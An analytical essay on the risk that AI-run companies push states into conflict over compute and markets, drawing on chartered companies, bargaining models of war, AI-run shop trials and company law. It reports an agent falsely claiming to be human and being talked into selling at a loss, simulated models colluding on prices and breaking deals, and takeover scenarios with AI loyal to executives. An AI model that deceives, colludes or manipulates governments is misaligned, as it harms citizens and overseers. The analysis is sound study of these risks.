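# AI-run companies and the risk that they push governments into conflict over chips, energy and markets

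## How companies can draw states into wars, and what changes when AI runs the company

An AI-run company is one in which AI systems make most business decisions, including those about spending, contracts and dealings with government, whether or not people own it. The systems that could do this are AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, payment accounts and code. An AI-run company would need chips, electricity and customers, and other countries control part of the supply of each. The risk is that the company pushes its own government into conflict with another state to secure them. "Conflict" here means war, but also milder actions between states that harm both, such as sanctions, export bans and the seizure of property.

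No AI-run company is known to lobby governments at scale today, so the evidence comes from imperfect comparisons with AI developers run by people, small businesses run by AI agents, and companies of the past. Some of those past companies had armies, which makes them the best place to start.

### Chartered companies

Chartered companies were companies that held special rights from a state, often a monopoly of some trade and sometimes the right to govern territory or make war. Historians call the war-making kind "company-states", a term that a reviewer for Connections credits to the historian Philip Stern. *Outsourcing Empire*, by Phillips and Sharman, describes them as for-profit trading firms whose charters gave them sovereign powers. According to an Independent Institute review of the book, rulers granted the privilege of using force in return for capital from expanding trade.

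The Dutch East India Company (VOC) dates from 20 March 1602. The Dutch Republic was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and its government pressed six rival trading firms into a single company that could serve as a weapon, according to the Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*. The States General, the Republic's federal assembly, set the company up under a charter translated in Reynders and Gerritsen (2009), *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*. For twenty-one years, the charter barred all other Dutch ships from sailing east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, on pain of confiscation. Within that area the company could build forts, appoint governors, keep armed forces and make contracts with foreign princes in the name of the States General. It used these powers to conquer the Banda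 islands for their nutmeg and mace, and in 1667 it captured Makassar, the last harbour where merchants could buy cloves outside its control. The state nationalised the company in 1796 and revoked the charter on 1 January 1800.

The English East India Company was slightly older. Elizabeth I granted its charter on 31 December 1600, with a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade in the same half of the world. *The Rise of the Company-State*, an online commentary on the two charters, stresses that the companies started out differently. Private merchants formed the English one, and its first charter lacked the explicit powers of war and diplomacy that the Dutch company had. Each of the company's three "Presidencies" in India (Bengal, Bombay and Madras) later kept its own army. According to the National Army Museum, these armies began as a handful of guards and grew from the 1740s as the rivalry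 between Britain and France spread to India, and the Crown sometimes lent them regular British units. By 1803 the company had 260,000 soldiers, according to Hodder Education Magazines' *Clive and Hastings in India*. Roos, writing for History.com, says this was twice the size of Britain's standing army.

### Who acts for whom

A principal is a party that has someone else, a delegate, act for it. (Economists call the delegate an "agent", which could be confused with an AI agent.) Citizens are the principals of their government, the government is the principal of any company it charters, subsidises or hires, and the company's owners are the principals of the managers who run it. In each case, the delegate usually knows more about its own work than the principal does and has its own interests, so it can serve itself at the principal's expense.

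The VOC had trouble at every link in this chain. When its charter came up for renewal, towns and provinces traded their support for privileges such as seats on the company's boards, the Nationaal Archief reports, so those meant to judge the company for the public had a private stake in the decision. The States General had wanted to use the company as a weapon, but under the charter the country could not use its ships, cannon or ammunition without the company's consent. Until fixed salaries replaced their commission in 1647, the directors took one per cent of what each fleet cost to send out and one per cent of the profits when it returned, so a more expensive fleet paid them more whatever it brought home. They also kept the shareholders' capital past the ten years after which the charter promised it back, with the States General's support.

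Overseas staff were even harder to control from Europe. The Independent Institute's reviewer thinks the English company managed them better than the Dutch one because it gave them more freedom to trade privately for their own profit.

When AI runs the company, an AI system replaces the managers. This removes part of the problem, because software earns no commission and doesn't profit personally. But the system will still act on the objective its training and instructions have given it, and if that objective amounts to growth for the company, a conflict that brings growth will serve it. The developer that trained the model also shapes that objective, and may be neither the company's owner nor from the same country.

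A second difference is that human managers usually share the burdens of a war. They mostly live in the country whose government they lobby, pay its war taxes, and may have children of military age. An AI system has none of these burdens, although it depends on data centres that an enemy could bomb or cut off from power. The older methods of keeping delegates loyal also depend on the delegate being a person. Under the VOC's charter, governors swore an oath to both the States General and the company, and each new director had to stake at least 1,000 Flemish pounds of his own money (500 in Hoorn and Enkhuizen). Nobody knows what it would mean for an AI agent to swear an oath or stake its own money.

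### Why states fail to settle

Self-serving delegates do not by themselves explain a war. War destroys wealth, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the fighting ends in and keep what they spent. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made it the central puzzle why states fail to settle when they can foresee these costs. Suppose two governments both expect that a war would leave one of them with most of a disputed region, at great expense to each. They could draw the line in about the same place without fighting. Fearon calls the set of settlements that both prefer to fighting the bargaining range, and shows that under broad conditions it is not empty. An explanation of a war therefore has to identify what kept a state from getting much the same by negotiation, not only what it stood to gain by fighting.

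His first answer is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. A government that discloses a war plan to prove it would succeed may ruin the plan. What governments say therefore proves little, and they sometimes run a real risk of war to show they are serious.

Fearon also points to commitment problems, which arise because no authority above states can hold them to a bargain. A state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to making no further demands once it is strong, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now. On Fearon's account, the rival fears a future attack less than the peace it will have to accept later. He gives the Winter War of 1939 as a related case. Stalin seems to have thought some tiny Finnish islands necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to cede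 them, largely because the Finns did not trust him to stop there, and the two countries may therefore have ended up in a costly war that both wished to avoid.

Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but states can usually compensate the loser, trade one issue against another or take turns. When a dispute seems to allow no compromise, he suspects that domestic politics is the cause. Indivisibility still matters here because a company could convince its government that no share of some supply was safe in foreign hands, and the government would then treat a divisible good as indivisible.

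Fearon sets aside one more explanation, though he thinks it is very important in practice. The people who decide on war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Jackson and Morelli build a model around this idea in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader's "political bias" by comparing the leader's share of the gains from a war with their share of the costs. If neither leader is biased and the two states can make binding treaties, some payment from one state to the other will always avoid the war. If the bias is strong enough, sometimes no payment will, even when each government knows exactly how strong the other is. The sources of bias they list include benefits to friends or companies with which a leader has ties.

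A company's profits and losses affect a state's decision to go to war only so far as they influence the people who decide, through money, advice or a situation that leaves them little choice.

Jackson and Morelli also find that a country can do better with a somewhat biased leader, since a belligerent negotiator extracts more from other states. A government may likewise choose to maintain close ties with an aggressive company, without having been deceived by it. The VOC is an example, at least at its founding, when the Dutch Republic was already at war and drew the company into it. An observer therefore can't tell which of the two is leading just because a company and its government agree.

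### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

A company might fight a state with its own forces. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a fictional example in which robotics firms with self-sustaining fleets of machines end up in armed conflict with governments, including their own.

A company might take over a state without any fighting. In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines one developer getting so far ahead that the police and the military need its systems to defend themselves. If those systems were loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed with double agents.

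The remaining danger, and the one discussed from here on, is that a company gets one state to fight another. The government keeps its army and its authority, makes the decision itself through its usual procedures, and may never stop believing that it acted in the national interest. A company needs far less for this than for the other two dangers, because it needs only influence over a government that already has the means to wage war, not robot fleets or a decisive lead in technology.

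It also fits present conditions better, because a firm without an army has to rely on a state's. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares the power of today's technology firms to the East India Company's but concedes that they may lack its economic and military weight. (The essay credits the company with half of global trade. Hodder Education Magazines gives half of Britain's trade, which is more plausible.)

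### How a company reaches the decision, and what it would be after

A company can influence a government by lobbying and spending money, by controlling what officials and voters know, and by making commitments that the government later feels bound to defend. The VOC had all three kinds of influence. Its directors were close to the ruling families of the Dutch cities, and seats on its boards were traded as political favours. Its returning commanders owed the States General a written report on each voyage, so much of what the government learned about Asia came from the company's employees. According to the Nationaal Archief, doubts about the company's methods arose only late in the eighteenth century. The company's representatives also signed contracts with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, so a merchant's deal committed the Dutch state. Such a deal can be a fait accompli, a change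 made before others can object and hard to undo afterwards.

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) wanted spices and the exclusive right to sell them. An AI-run company would want compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems, and access to markets where it could earn the money to pay for it. Ordinary firms buy computers too, but an AI-run company's compute is also its workforce. More compute would let it run more copies of its AI manager, so there may be no obvious point at which it has enough.

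States have their own reasons to want the same thing. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes the tension between the United States and China over access to high-performance computing. Fearon observes that the things states bargain over are often sources of military power themselves, with territory as his main example. If armed forces come to depend on AI as heavily as Planned Obsolescence expects, compute will be such a source too. A concession on chips today would then weaken the side that made it in every later negotiation, as in the case of the Finnish islands.

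It is uncertain how far the parallel goes. Fearon adds in a footnote that this kind of commitment problem leads to war only under restrictive conditions, in which even the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in the odds of victory. Chips are countable, and governments can license them by the thousand, which ought to leave room for small and reversible bargains. A chip factory is harder to divide, because nobody can hand over a tenth of a working plant. Electricity lies somewhere between the two. It is divisible, but a data centre has to be built where power is available, which gives whoever governs that place leverage over the company. Market access seems the easiest to divide, tariff by tariff, but the VOC fought for it anyway because it wanted a monopoly.

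### What to ask, and in what order

The first question in judging a particular case is whether AI really runs the company. If a human board still makes the decisions, existing law on directors and lobbyists can apply to the people involved, and the case is much less new.

The next question is whether the company would gain from a conflict that harmed its state. That depends on the conflict, and the answer may well be no. When the Dutch went to war with Britain in 1780, the VOC's fleets could not get home, its credit collapsed and it soon survived only on government support. A company that relies on foreign factories for its chips could fare just as badly in a war near those factories, but it could profit from a ban on a competitor's exports.

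If the company does stand to gain, the next question is how it is influencing the government, whether through money, information or commitments abroad. A company that would gain but has no means of influence is not yet a threat. Checks are chosen last because they depend on how the company exerts its influence. A register of lobbyists, for instance, does nothing about a data centre already built on disputed ground.

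## Judging whether AI really runs a company, in practice and in law

A company's own account of how far AI runs it is weak evidence. A start-up gets press coverage by announcing that an AI is in charge, while a large firm that wants to reassure regulators will insist that its people are, and can usually produce somebody's signature to prove it. It is safer to find out who holds four powers:

- Who commits the company's money?
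- Who can reverse a decision in time?
- Who instructs the lawyers and lobbyists?
- Who could switch the system off?

Spending decisions should be weighed by value, because counting them is misleading. If an AI agent orders candles every day and a person signs the lease, the agent makes nearly all the spending decisions but commits very little of the money. The useful documents are the bank mandate, the payment card limits and the rule on which contracts need a second approval. Long commitments matter most, because a fifteen-year electricity contract, unlike a shipment of candles, ties a company to a place and perhaps to the politics there.

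Whether an owner can reverse an AI's decision depends mostly on timing. An owner who reads a weekly report can cancel a stock order but can't take back a letter to a minister. Requiring approval in advance is a stronger check, although a person who approves everything may not be reviewing the proposals. A low refusal rate doesn't prove this, because the proposals may simply be good. Better evidence is whether the reviewer had the time and information to refuse, and what happened the last time anyone did.

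Companies deal with governments largely through lawyers and lobbyists, who work on instruction, so who instructs them is a separate question. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13 treats an organisation as a client that acts through its "duly authorized constituents", such as officers and employees, so a US lawyer will normally want to take instructions from a person. That person may only be forwarding what an AI agent wrote, so an assessment needs to establish who or what drafted the instructions and whether the person who passed them on could have changed them.

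The owners may be able to order the system switched off, and the model's developer or the firm that hosts it may be able to cut off access. But perhaps none of them will dare to if the company can't pay its staff or buy electricity without the system.

A company is AI-run if AI agents commit most of its money and write the instructions to its lawyers and lobbyists, even if its owners could stop it tomorrow. Whether the owners could stop it determines only how urgent the case is.

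### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, is one of the few real businesses whose owners say an AI agent runs them. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how much AI agents can handle, opened it on 1 April 2026. The agent, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna started with $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, say they don't want to build a chain of such shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that they expect AI-run businesses to come anyway and would rather run one first, while monitoring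 everything it does.

Luna makes most of the purchases. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, posted under Luna's name thirteen days after the opening, claims that the agent ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on consignment and changed the staff schedule, all without prior approval. Luna went to "the Board", meaning the humans, when a checkout tool broke. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* repeats Petersson's remark to USA Today that Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease.

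The lease is a large exception, though. Andon Labs signed it for three years at $7,500 a month, a total of $270,000, which is nearly three times Luna's whole budget. So people have committed most of the money, even though Luna makes most of the spending decisions.

The clearest evidence on who can reverse a decision comes from August, when the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the policy had "disappeared from Luna's memory". For months the agent only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs staff then asked it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and staff reviewed the recommendation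 and carried it out.

In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Andon Labs said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human, but admitted that it had needed to remind Luna to act. Barmann's impression is that the humans led Luna to the decision. That seems right, because people prompted the decision, approved it and could have stopped it.

The Next Web goes further and claims that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. That is probably too strong, because Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone, and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of everyone who works in the shop and guarantees their pay. It has also promised that no one's livelihood will depend on an AI's judgement alone, though it qualified that promise with "for now"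 (Fortune, 2026).

Luna is not known to have instructed a lawyer or a lobbyist. Andon Labs obtained the permits for the shop, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The lab also signed the lease and employs the staff, so it would have to handle any legal dispute over the permits, the lease or employment.

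Andon Labs could also switch Luna off, and a visit in June suggests what would happen if it did. Two people from the psychiatry division of Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't accept any form of payment, because nobody had authorised it. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A gift shop can survive such disruption, but a firm whose AI agents buy the fuel for a power plant could not, and its owners would hesitate much longer before switching the agents off.

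Luna therefore handles much of the shop's daily business, and Andon Labs runs the company. Felix, one of the clerks, played down Luna's role, telling IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist (repeated in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). He sometimes ignores Luna's requests to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended.

The shop has not made a profit. NDTV reported that it lost about $13,000 within its first month, and in September an SFGate reporter found about $60,000 of the original $100,000 left. The $40,000 drop isn't necessarily all a loss, since some of the money presumably went on fittings and stock. By Luna's estimate, the shop needs to take in about $500 a day to break even. SFGate found that revenue was well below the cost of running the AI model alone.

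Many of the lapses came from Luna losing track of things. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. NDTV reports that the shop closed for three days because Luna had scheduled nobody. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus up for sale. It judged people poorly too. After the dismissal, it quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

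### A café, a vending machine and simulated businesses

Andon Labs runs a similar trial in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, manages a café with human baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports sales of more than $5,700 between mid-April and early May, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and, when the staff objected, suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026). Mona did better with administration. It advertised for baristas, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers on its own, and Fortune reports that the café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

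In an earlier, smaller trial called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. They told it, in instructions that Willison (2025) partly reproduces, that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic admits that Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and sold tungsten cubes well below cost when employees goaded it.

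In the second phase, the agent had a newer model, a customer database, inventory tools and payment links. According to The Next Web, revenue improved and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. But the agent was still naive, and Anthropic recorded worrying lapses in how it handled contracts, security threats and impostors. Wall Street Journal reporters, who had their own machine, talked the agent into giving away its entire stock.

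The agents get much more freedom in simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI model runs an imaginary vending-machine business for a simulated year. It manages stock, prices, dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refunds, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). A newer version puts several models in competition. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

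The simulated businesses are the only ones here in which AI commits all the money and nobody steps in, and the only ones in which nothing real is at stake. This may be why they made agreements on price, which would be illegal between real competitors in most countries. In the San Francisco shop, a person might have noticed such an agreement, and Petersson has said the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision.

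### What the trials say about large firms

The losses are poor evidence that AI could not run a large company. Forgotten rotas and policies are record-keeping problems, which large firms already have software to handle. The agent in Project Vend did better once it had similar tools. Luna also runs on a weaker model than those in the latest simulation. A profit would not have proved much either, because a shop's mistakes are cheap and quickly noticed, while a company that negotiates for chip supplies may wait years to learn whether it chose well.

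An agent's naivety is more worrying when it runs a larger company. If customers can talk an agent into selling at a loss, a supplier, rival or foreign government might talk it into something more harmful. An investigator who finds that an AI system instructs the company's lobbyists should therefore also ask who has influenced the system.

How often people intervened at Andon Market is a bad guide to other companies, because the lab had reasons to intervene both less and more than an ordinary owner would. It wanted to see what Luna would do, so it held back where an ordinary owner would have acted. Petersson said a human boss would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. But the lab also knew journalists were watching, and it took more care over the staff than a firm under pressure to cut costs might.

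The trials did not cover dealings with government, which matter most here. They also all began with an announcement that an AI was in charge. A large firm is more likely to hand over control one department at a time, perhaps starting with purchasing and pricing and adding contracts later, while the same people keep signing the documents. Because the change would have no clear date, anyone judging the firm would need to ask the four questions again every year or so, separately for each kind of decision.

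Trials of AI-run companies will soon extend beyond Andon Labs. In September 2026 it offered outsiders a research preview of Pion, the platform it uses for its own businesses, which gives agents email, phone and banking. Some users will review their agents' decisions less closely than Andon Labs does, which raises the question of whether the law would let them stop reviewing them altogether.

### Can a company exist with no humans in it?

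Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. AI systems do not have it, so somebody other than Luna had to sign the lease. But an AI system that could control a company might not need legal personality of its own, because the company already has it.

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies have traditionally incorporated, requires every director of an ordinary business corporation to be a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires companies to have at least one such director. Neither rule ensures that the human directors make any of the company's decisions.

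The American limited liability company, or LLC, is looser. Its owners are called members, and they can settle most of how it works in a private contract, the operating agreement. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) and in later articles that this freedom goes far enough to leave a company with no members. The argument runs roughly as follows:

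1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular AI system determines.
3. The agreement also provides that the company will continue without members.
4. The person withdraws.

The company that remains can still own property and make contracts, and an AI system's output determines which ones. No legislature or court has had to recognise the system as a person, because it acts through the company, which the law already recognises.

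The arrangement works only if the company survives the founder's withdrawal. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted in some form, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that the founder can contract out of this rule because it is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. In states that insist on a member, two LLCs could each become the sole member of the other, which would meet the requirement without a human member.

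In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI regulation, rejected Bayern's reading. The model act itself gives good grounds for doubt. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it would be odd for one to keep governing a company after the last member had left. The 90 days also look like time to find a new member, which suggests that the drafters thought of a company without members as an accident to repair. A court could well decide that they never meant to allow a company to stay that way permanently. The mutual-ownership version is harder to dismiss on the wording, since companies may own other companies, but a judge who thought the arrangement a sham would have the same reasons to disregard it.

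If Bayern is right, the usual remedies are weak. Under the model act, a member can ask a court to dissolve an LLC whose business is unlawful, but this company has no members. State officials can dissolve a company that fails to pay its fees or file its reports, but an AI agent could do both. Banks may be a bigger obstacle than company law. US rules in force since 2018 generally require them to identify an individual who controls a company when it opens an account. The AI system would need to find a human willing to be named as that individual, or operate without a bank account.

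Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, accepted Bayern's argument and worked out its consequences in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), whose title refers to legal entities that no human controls. He expected them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over human-controlled ones. That prediction has little bearing on a large firm that sells to the public, because such a firm has good commercial reasons to keep some humans whom banks and customers can hold to account.

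He argued that an algorithm could lawfully control most types of company in most countries, not only the American LLC. He thought it nearly impossible for any one government to regulate this, because companies can quickly move their registration to another jurisdiction and jurisdictions compete to attract them. He also observed that governments, especially American ones, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter. If so, an investigator can't answer any of the four questions from the companies register and will need the bank mandate, the contracts and the correspondence.

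### Laws on blockchain organisations and on AI as a person

Some legislatures have already allowed companies to be partly managed by software. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Its members usually vote with digital tokens. A 2021 Wyoming law let DAOs register as a kind of LLC and, in its original form, allowed them to describe themselves as "algorithmically managed".

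The Wyoming law allowed algorithmic management only if someone could update the underlying programs, so people might still be able to reverse what the programs do. The organisation would also dissolve if it approved no proposals and took no action for a year. A separate 2024 Wyoming law for nonprofit associations of this kind requires at least 100 members.

Legislators evidently had human members in mind, but a token doesn't show who holds it. An AI agent with access to a digital wallet could buy tokens and vote, and a single holder could control many wallets. The programs these laws cover also mostly follow fixed rules that anyone can read in advance. An AI model that decides case by case is much harder to predict, so a legislature that was comfortable with management by fixed rules may not have considered management by an AI model.

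Other states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho declared in 2022 that artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a person. These laws would stop a court from treating Luna as a tenant or an employer in its own right. They do much less against Bayern's scheme, in which the company signs everything and nobody claims that the AI system is a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by also barring AI systems from serving as company officers, directors or managers, but a human manager could still follow an AI system's advice every time.

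### Argentina's bill

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has announced a bill that addresses the question in company law. Article 14 deals with automated companies, article 102 with the use of AI in management and articles 258 to 265 with blockchain organisations. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister in charge of deregulation, has defended the bill, but judges, industry and more than thirty civil organisations have objected to it.

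Accounts conflict on whether the bill's original text required a human in an automated company, so the bill can't yet be cited as evidence of whether a state is ready to charter companies without people. There is now a promise of a human representative, but the role could take very different forms. A representative who only receives court papers would give the authorities an address and leave every decision to the software. One who had to approve large contracts before they took effect would have real power over the company's money, provided the law also gave them the time and information to refuse. The law would need a separate provision for dealings with government, since a representative who signs contracts may never see what the company's AI agents write to lobbyists.

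## Working out whether the company gains from a conflict that costs its state

A company can profit from a war that makes its own country poorer if its share of the war's gains is larger than its share of the costs. A worked example with invented numbers shows when this happens.

States A and B dispute a supply of chips worth 100, which neither holds yet. If they fight, each has a 0.5 chance of taking all of it, and each spends 15 on the war whoever wins. War is worth 35 to A on average (half of 100, minus 15), so A gains by accepting any settlement that gives it more than 35. B's position is the same, so B will concede up to 65. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 35 to 65.

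Suppose that a company in A receives 40% of whatever A gets and bears 5% of A's war costs, through taxes and lost business. War is worth 19.25 to the company, which is 40% of 50 minus 5% of 15. The company would also receive 40% of A's share of a settlement, so it prefers war to any settlement that gives A less than 48.1. If B offers A 45, the two outcomes compare as follows.

| | Settlement at 45 | War, on average | Change |
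|---|---|---|---|
| State A as a whole | 45 | 35 | −10 |
| The company | 18 | 19.25 | +1.25 |
| Everyone else in A | 27 | 15.75 | −11.25 |

The company gains a little from war, while the rest of the country loses a lot. But the company would still prefer a settlement if the terms were good enough. If B offered 50, the company would get 20 and would want the government to sign. Anyone judging a real case therefore needs to know what settlement is on offer, as well as what the company would make from a war.

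### Jackson and Morelli's bias, applied to the example

On Jackson and Morelli's measure of political bias, where 1 means no bias, the company scores 8, because its 40% share of the gains is eight times its 5% share of the costs. But the bias that matters in their model is that of whoever makes the decision, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter.

Their model also differs from the chip example in what a country can lose. War costs each country a fraction C of its wealth, and the winner takes a further fraction G of the loser's wealth. If B is the leader's bias and p the chance of winning, the leader wants war when

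B × p × G × (the other country's wealth) > (C + (1 − p) × G) × (own wealth).

The left side is the expected gain, weighted by the bias, and the right side is the expected loss. In one of the paper's examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, C is 0.1 and G is 0.4. The expected gain is 20 and the expected loss is 30, so an unbiased leader stays at peace. A leader with a bias above 1.5 would attack unless the other side paid for peace. An unbiased opponent will pay up to 10, which is just enough to keep a leader with a bias of 3 from attacking. Two leaders who both have a bias of 3 will fight.

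In that example, a leader with the company's bias of 8 would demand at least 16.25. The opponent would still concede no more than 10, so there would be a war. The same bias is much less dangerous in the chip dispute. Even if the company made A's decision by itself, it would settle for anything above 48.1, and B would concede up to 65. If the company bore no war costs, it would still settle for 50.

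The difference arises because in Jackson and Morelli's model a defeated country gives up wealth it already had, and a biased leader hardly counts that loss. In the chip dispute, A risks only the damage and expense of fighting. Bias should therefore worry an investigator more when A could lose its own chip factories in a war than when the two states are competing for a new supply.

Jackson and Morelli also show that a large concession can be worse than a small one. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one has a leader with a bias of 4. If receiving 10 would raise that country's chance of winning a war from a half to three quarters, it would take the 10 and attack anyway. A payment of 8, which in their example barely changes the odds, would prevent the attack. They concede that the numbers may look contrived, but a delivery of chips could shift the odds just as sharply if it were large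 enough to make a new weapon possible.

A larger company can be less biased. In the model, a leader who keeps winning wars comes to own more of the country and so has more to lose from the next one. A company that bore half of A's war costs and took 40% of the gains would have a bias of 0.8, making it more cautious than the country as a whole. This is only partly reassuring, because a company that large would presumably also have more influence. Years of peace don't prove that nobody is biased either. In *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to long-serving leaders, war sometimes comes only after a substantial delay.

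### Buying the decision

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models how interest groups pay for trade policy. Each group offers political contributions that depend on which policy the government chooses, and politicians care about both total contributions and voters' welfare. In simplified form, the government maximises a × welfare + contributions, where a is the weight it puts on welfare.

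The model was designed for trade policy, so applying it to war is a stretch, but it gives a rough idea of the price. Rejecting the settlement of 45 lowers A's welfare by 10, which counts as 10a to the government. The company gains 1.25 and will pay no more than that, so it can buy the war only if 10a is less than 1.25, meaning a must be below 0.125. Such a government would give up eight units of its citizens' welfare for one unit of contributions.

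Evidence from trade policy suggests that few governments are likely to be that corrupt. In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) fitted the model to American import barriers in 1983 and found, to their surprise, that the government gave public welfare many times the weight it gave political contributions. This result covers one country in one year, and it may not apply to decisions about war, which voters may watch more closely than tariffs or have less information about.

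The threshold also depends heavily on B's offer. If B offers A only 40, war leaves A worse off by 5 and the company better off by 3.25, so the company can pay the government enough to choose war if a is below 0.65. If B offers 36, war leaves A worse off by 1 and the company better off by 4.85, and even a government that weighted welfare four times as heavily as contributions would accept the payment. Contributions are most dangerous when the settlement is barely better for A than war. Honest advisers are also most likely to disagree in that case, which makes the company's influence hard to prove.

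The company would gain 1.25 from the war and everyone else in A would lose 11.25, so they could easily outbid it. They rarely will, because the loss is spread over millions of people who would first have to organise. The government could also tax them to pay the company a sum between 1.25 and 11.25 for dropping its demand, and everyone would be better off than with a war. But this would reward any company that could credibly push for war. Jackson and Morelli's model leaves out the possibility that a country buys off its own leader.

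The company may gain without paying for a war. If it pays the government to hold out for 55 and B gives way, A gets 10 more than it was offered and the company gets 4 more. The risk is that B thinks the demand is a bluff.

That risk grows if companies lobby on both sides. *Trade Wars and Trade Talks* extends Grossman and Helpman's approach to national leaders who deal with each other while collecting contributions at home. Suppose that B also has a company that gets 40% of the gains and bears 5% of the costs, and that each company fully controls its government. A will then accept no less than 48.1 and B will concede no more than 51.9. The range of settlements acceptable to both sides shrinks from 30 to less than 4. Peace is still possible, but a small misjudgement by either side could end it.

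### Changing what the government believes

The company can get the same result without paying any contributions if it convinces the government that A would probably win. Suppose the government believes its chance of winning is 0.65 when it is really 0.5. War then seems to be worth 50, so the government rejects the offer of 45 in good faith. It would do the same if it believed its chance was anything above 0.60.

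A settlement is still possible at that point. The government would accept 50 or more and B would concede up to 65, so they could agree on 55. The company's exaggeration would then have gained A extra chips. War follows if B, knowing the true odds, refuses to improve its offer. The government wants more than B would ever concede only when it puts its chance of winning above 0.80.

Misjudging the cost of war has the same effect. A government that correctly put its chance of winning at 0.5 but expected to spend less than 5, instead of 15, would also turn down an offer of 45. A company could cause this mistake with an optimistic forecast of how quickly domestic factories could replace B's chips.

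A high value of a makes the war too expensive for a company to buy with contributions, but even a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare will reject a good settlement if it misjudges the odds. A company with 1.25 to gain would probably get a much better return from a misleading forecast than from a contribution.

### When seizure pays better than a settlement

In the example so far, the company receives 40% of A's chips however A obtains them, but in practice its share could well depend on the method. Under a settlement, B might sell to any buyer in A, and the company would have to compete with the others. After a seizure, A's government would immediately need somebody to run the captured factories, and might turn to the company as the only domestic one that could. Conquering the Banda islands had a similar attraction for the VOC, because it gave the VOC control of the supply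 that a trading agreement would have left with the islanders.

If the company gets 40% of seized gains but only 25% of negotiated ones, war is still worth 19.25 to it, while the settlement of 45 now pays it 11.25. It prefers war to any settlement that gives A less than 77. B will concede at most 65, so the company prefers war to every settlement B would sign. In Grossman and Helpman's model, the company could now spend up to 8 on contributions, which would be enough to persuade A's government to choose war if a was below 0.8.

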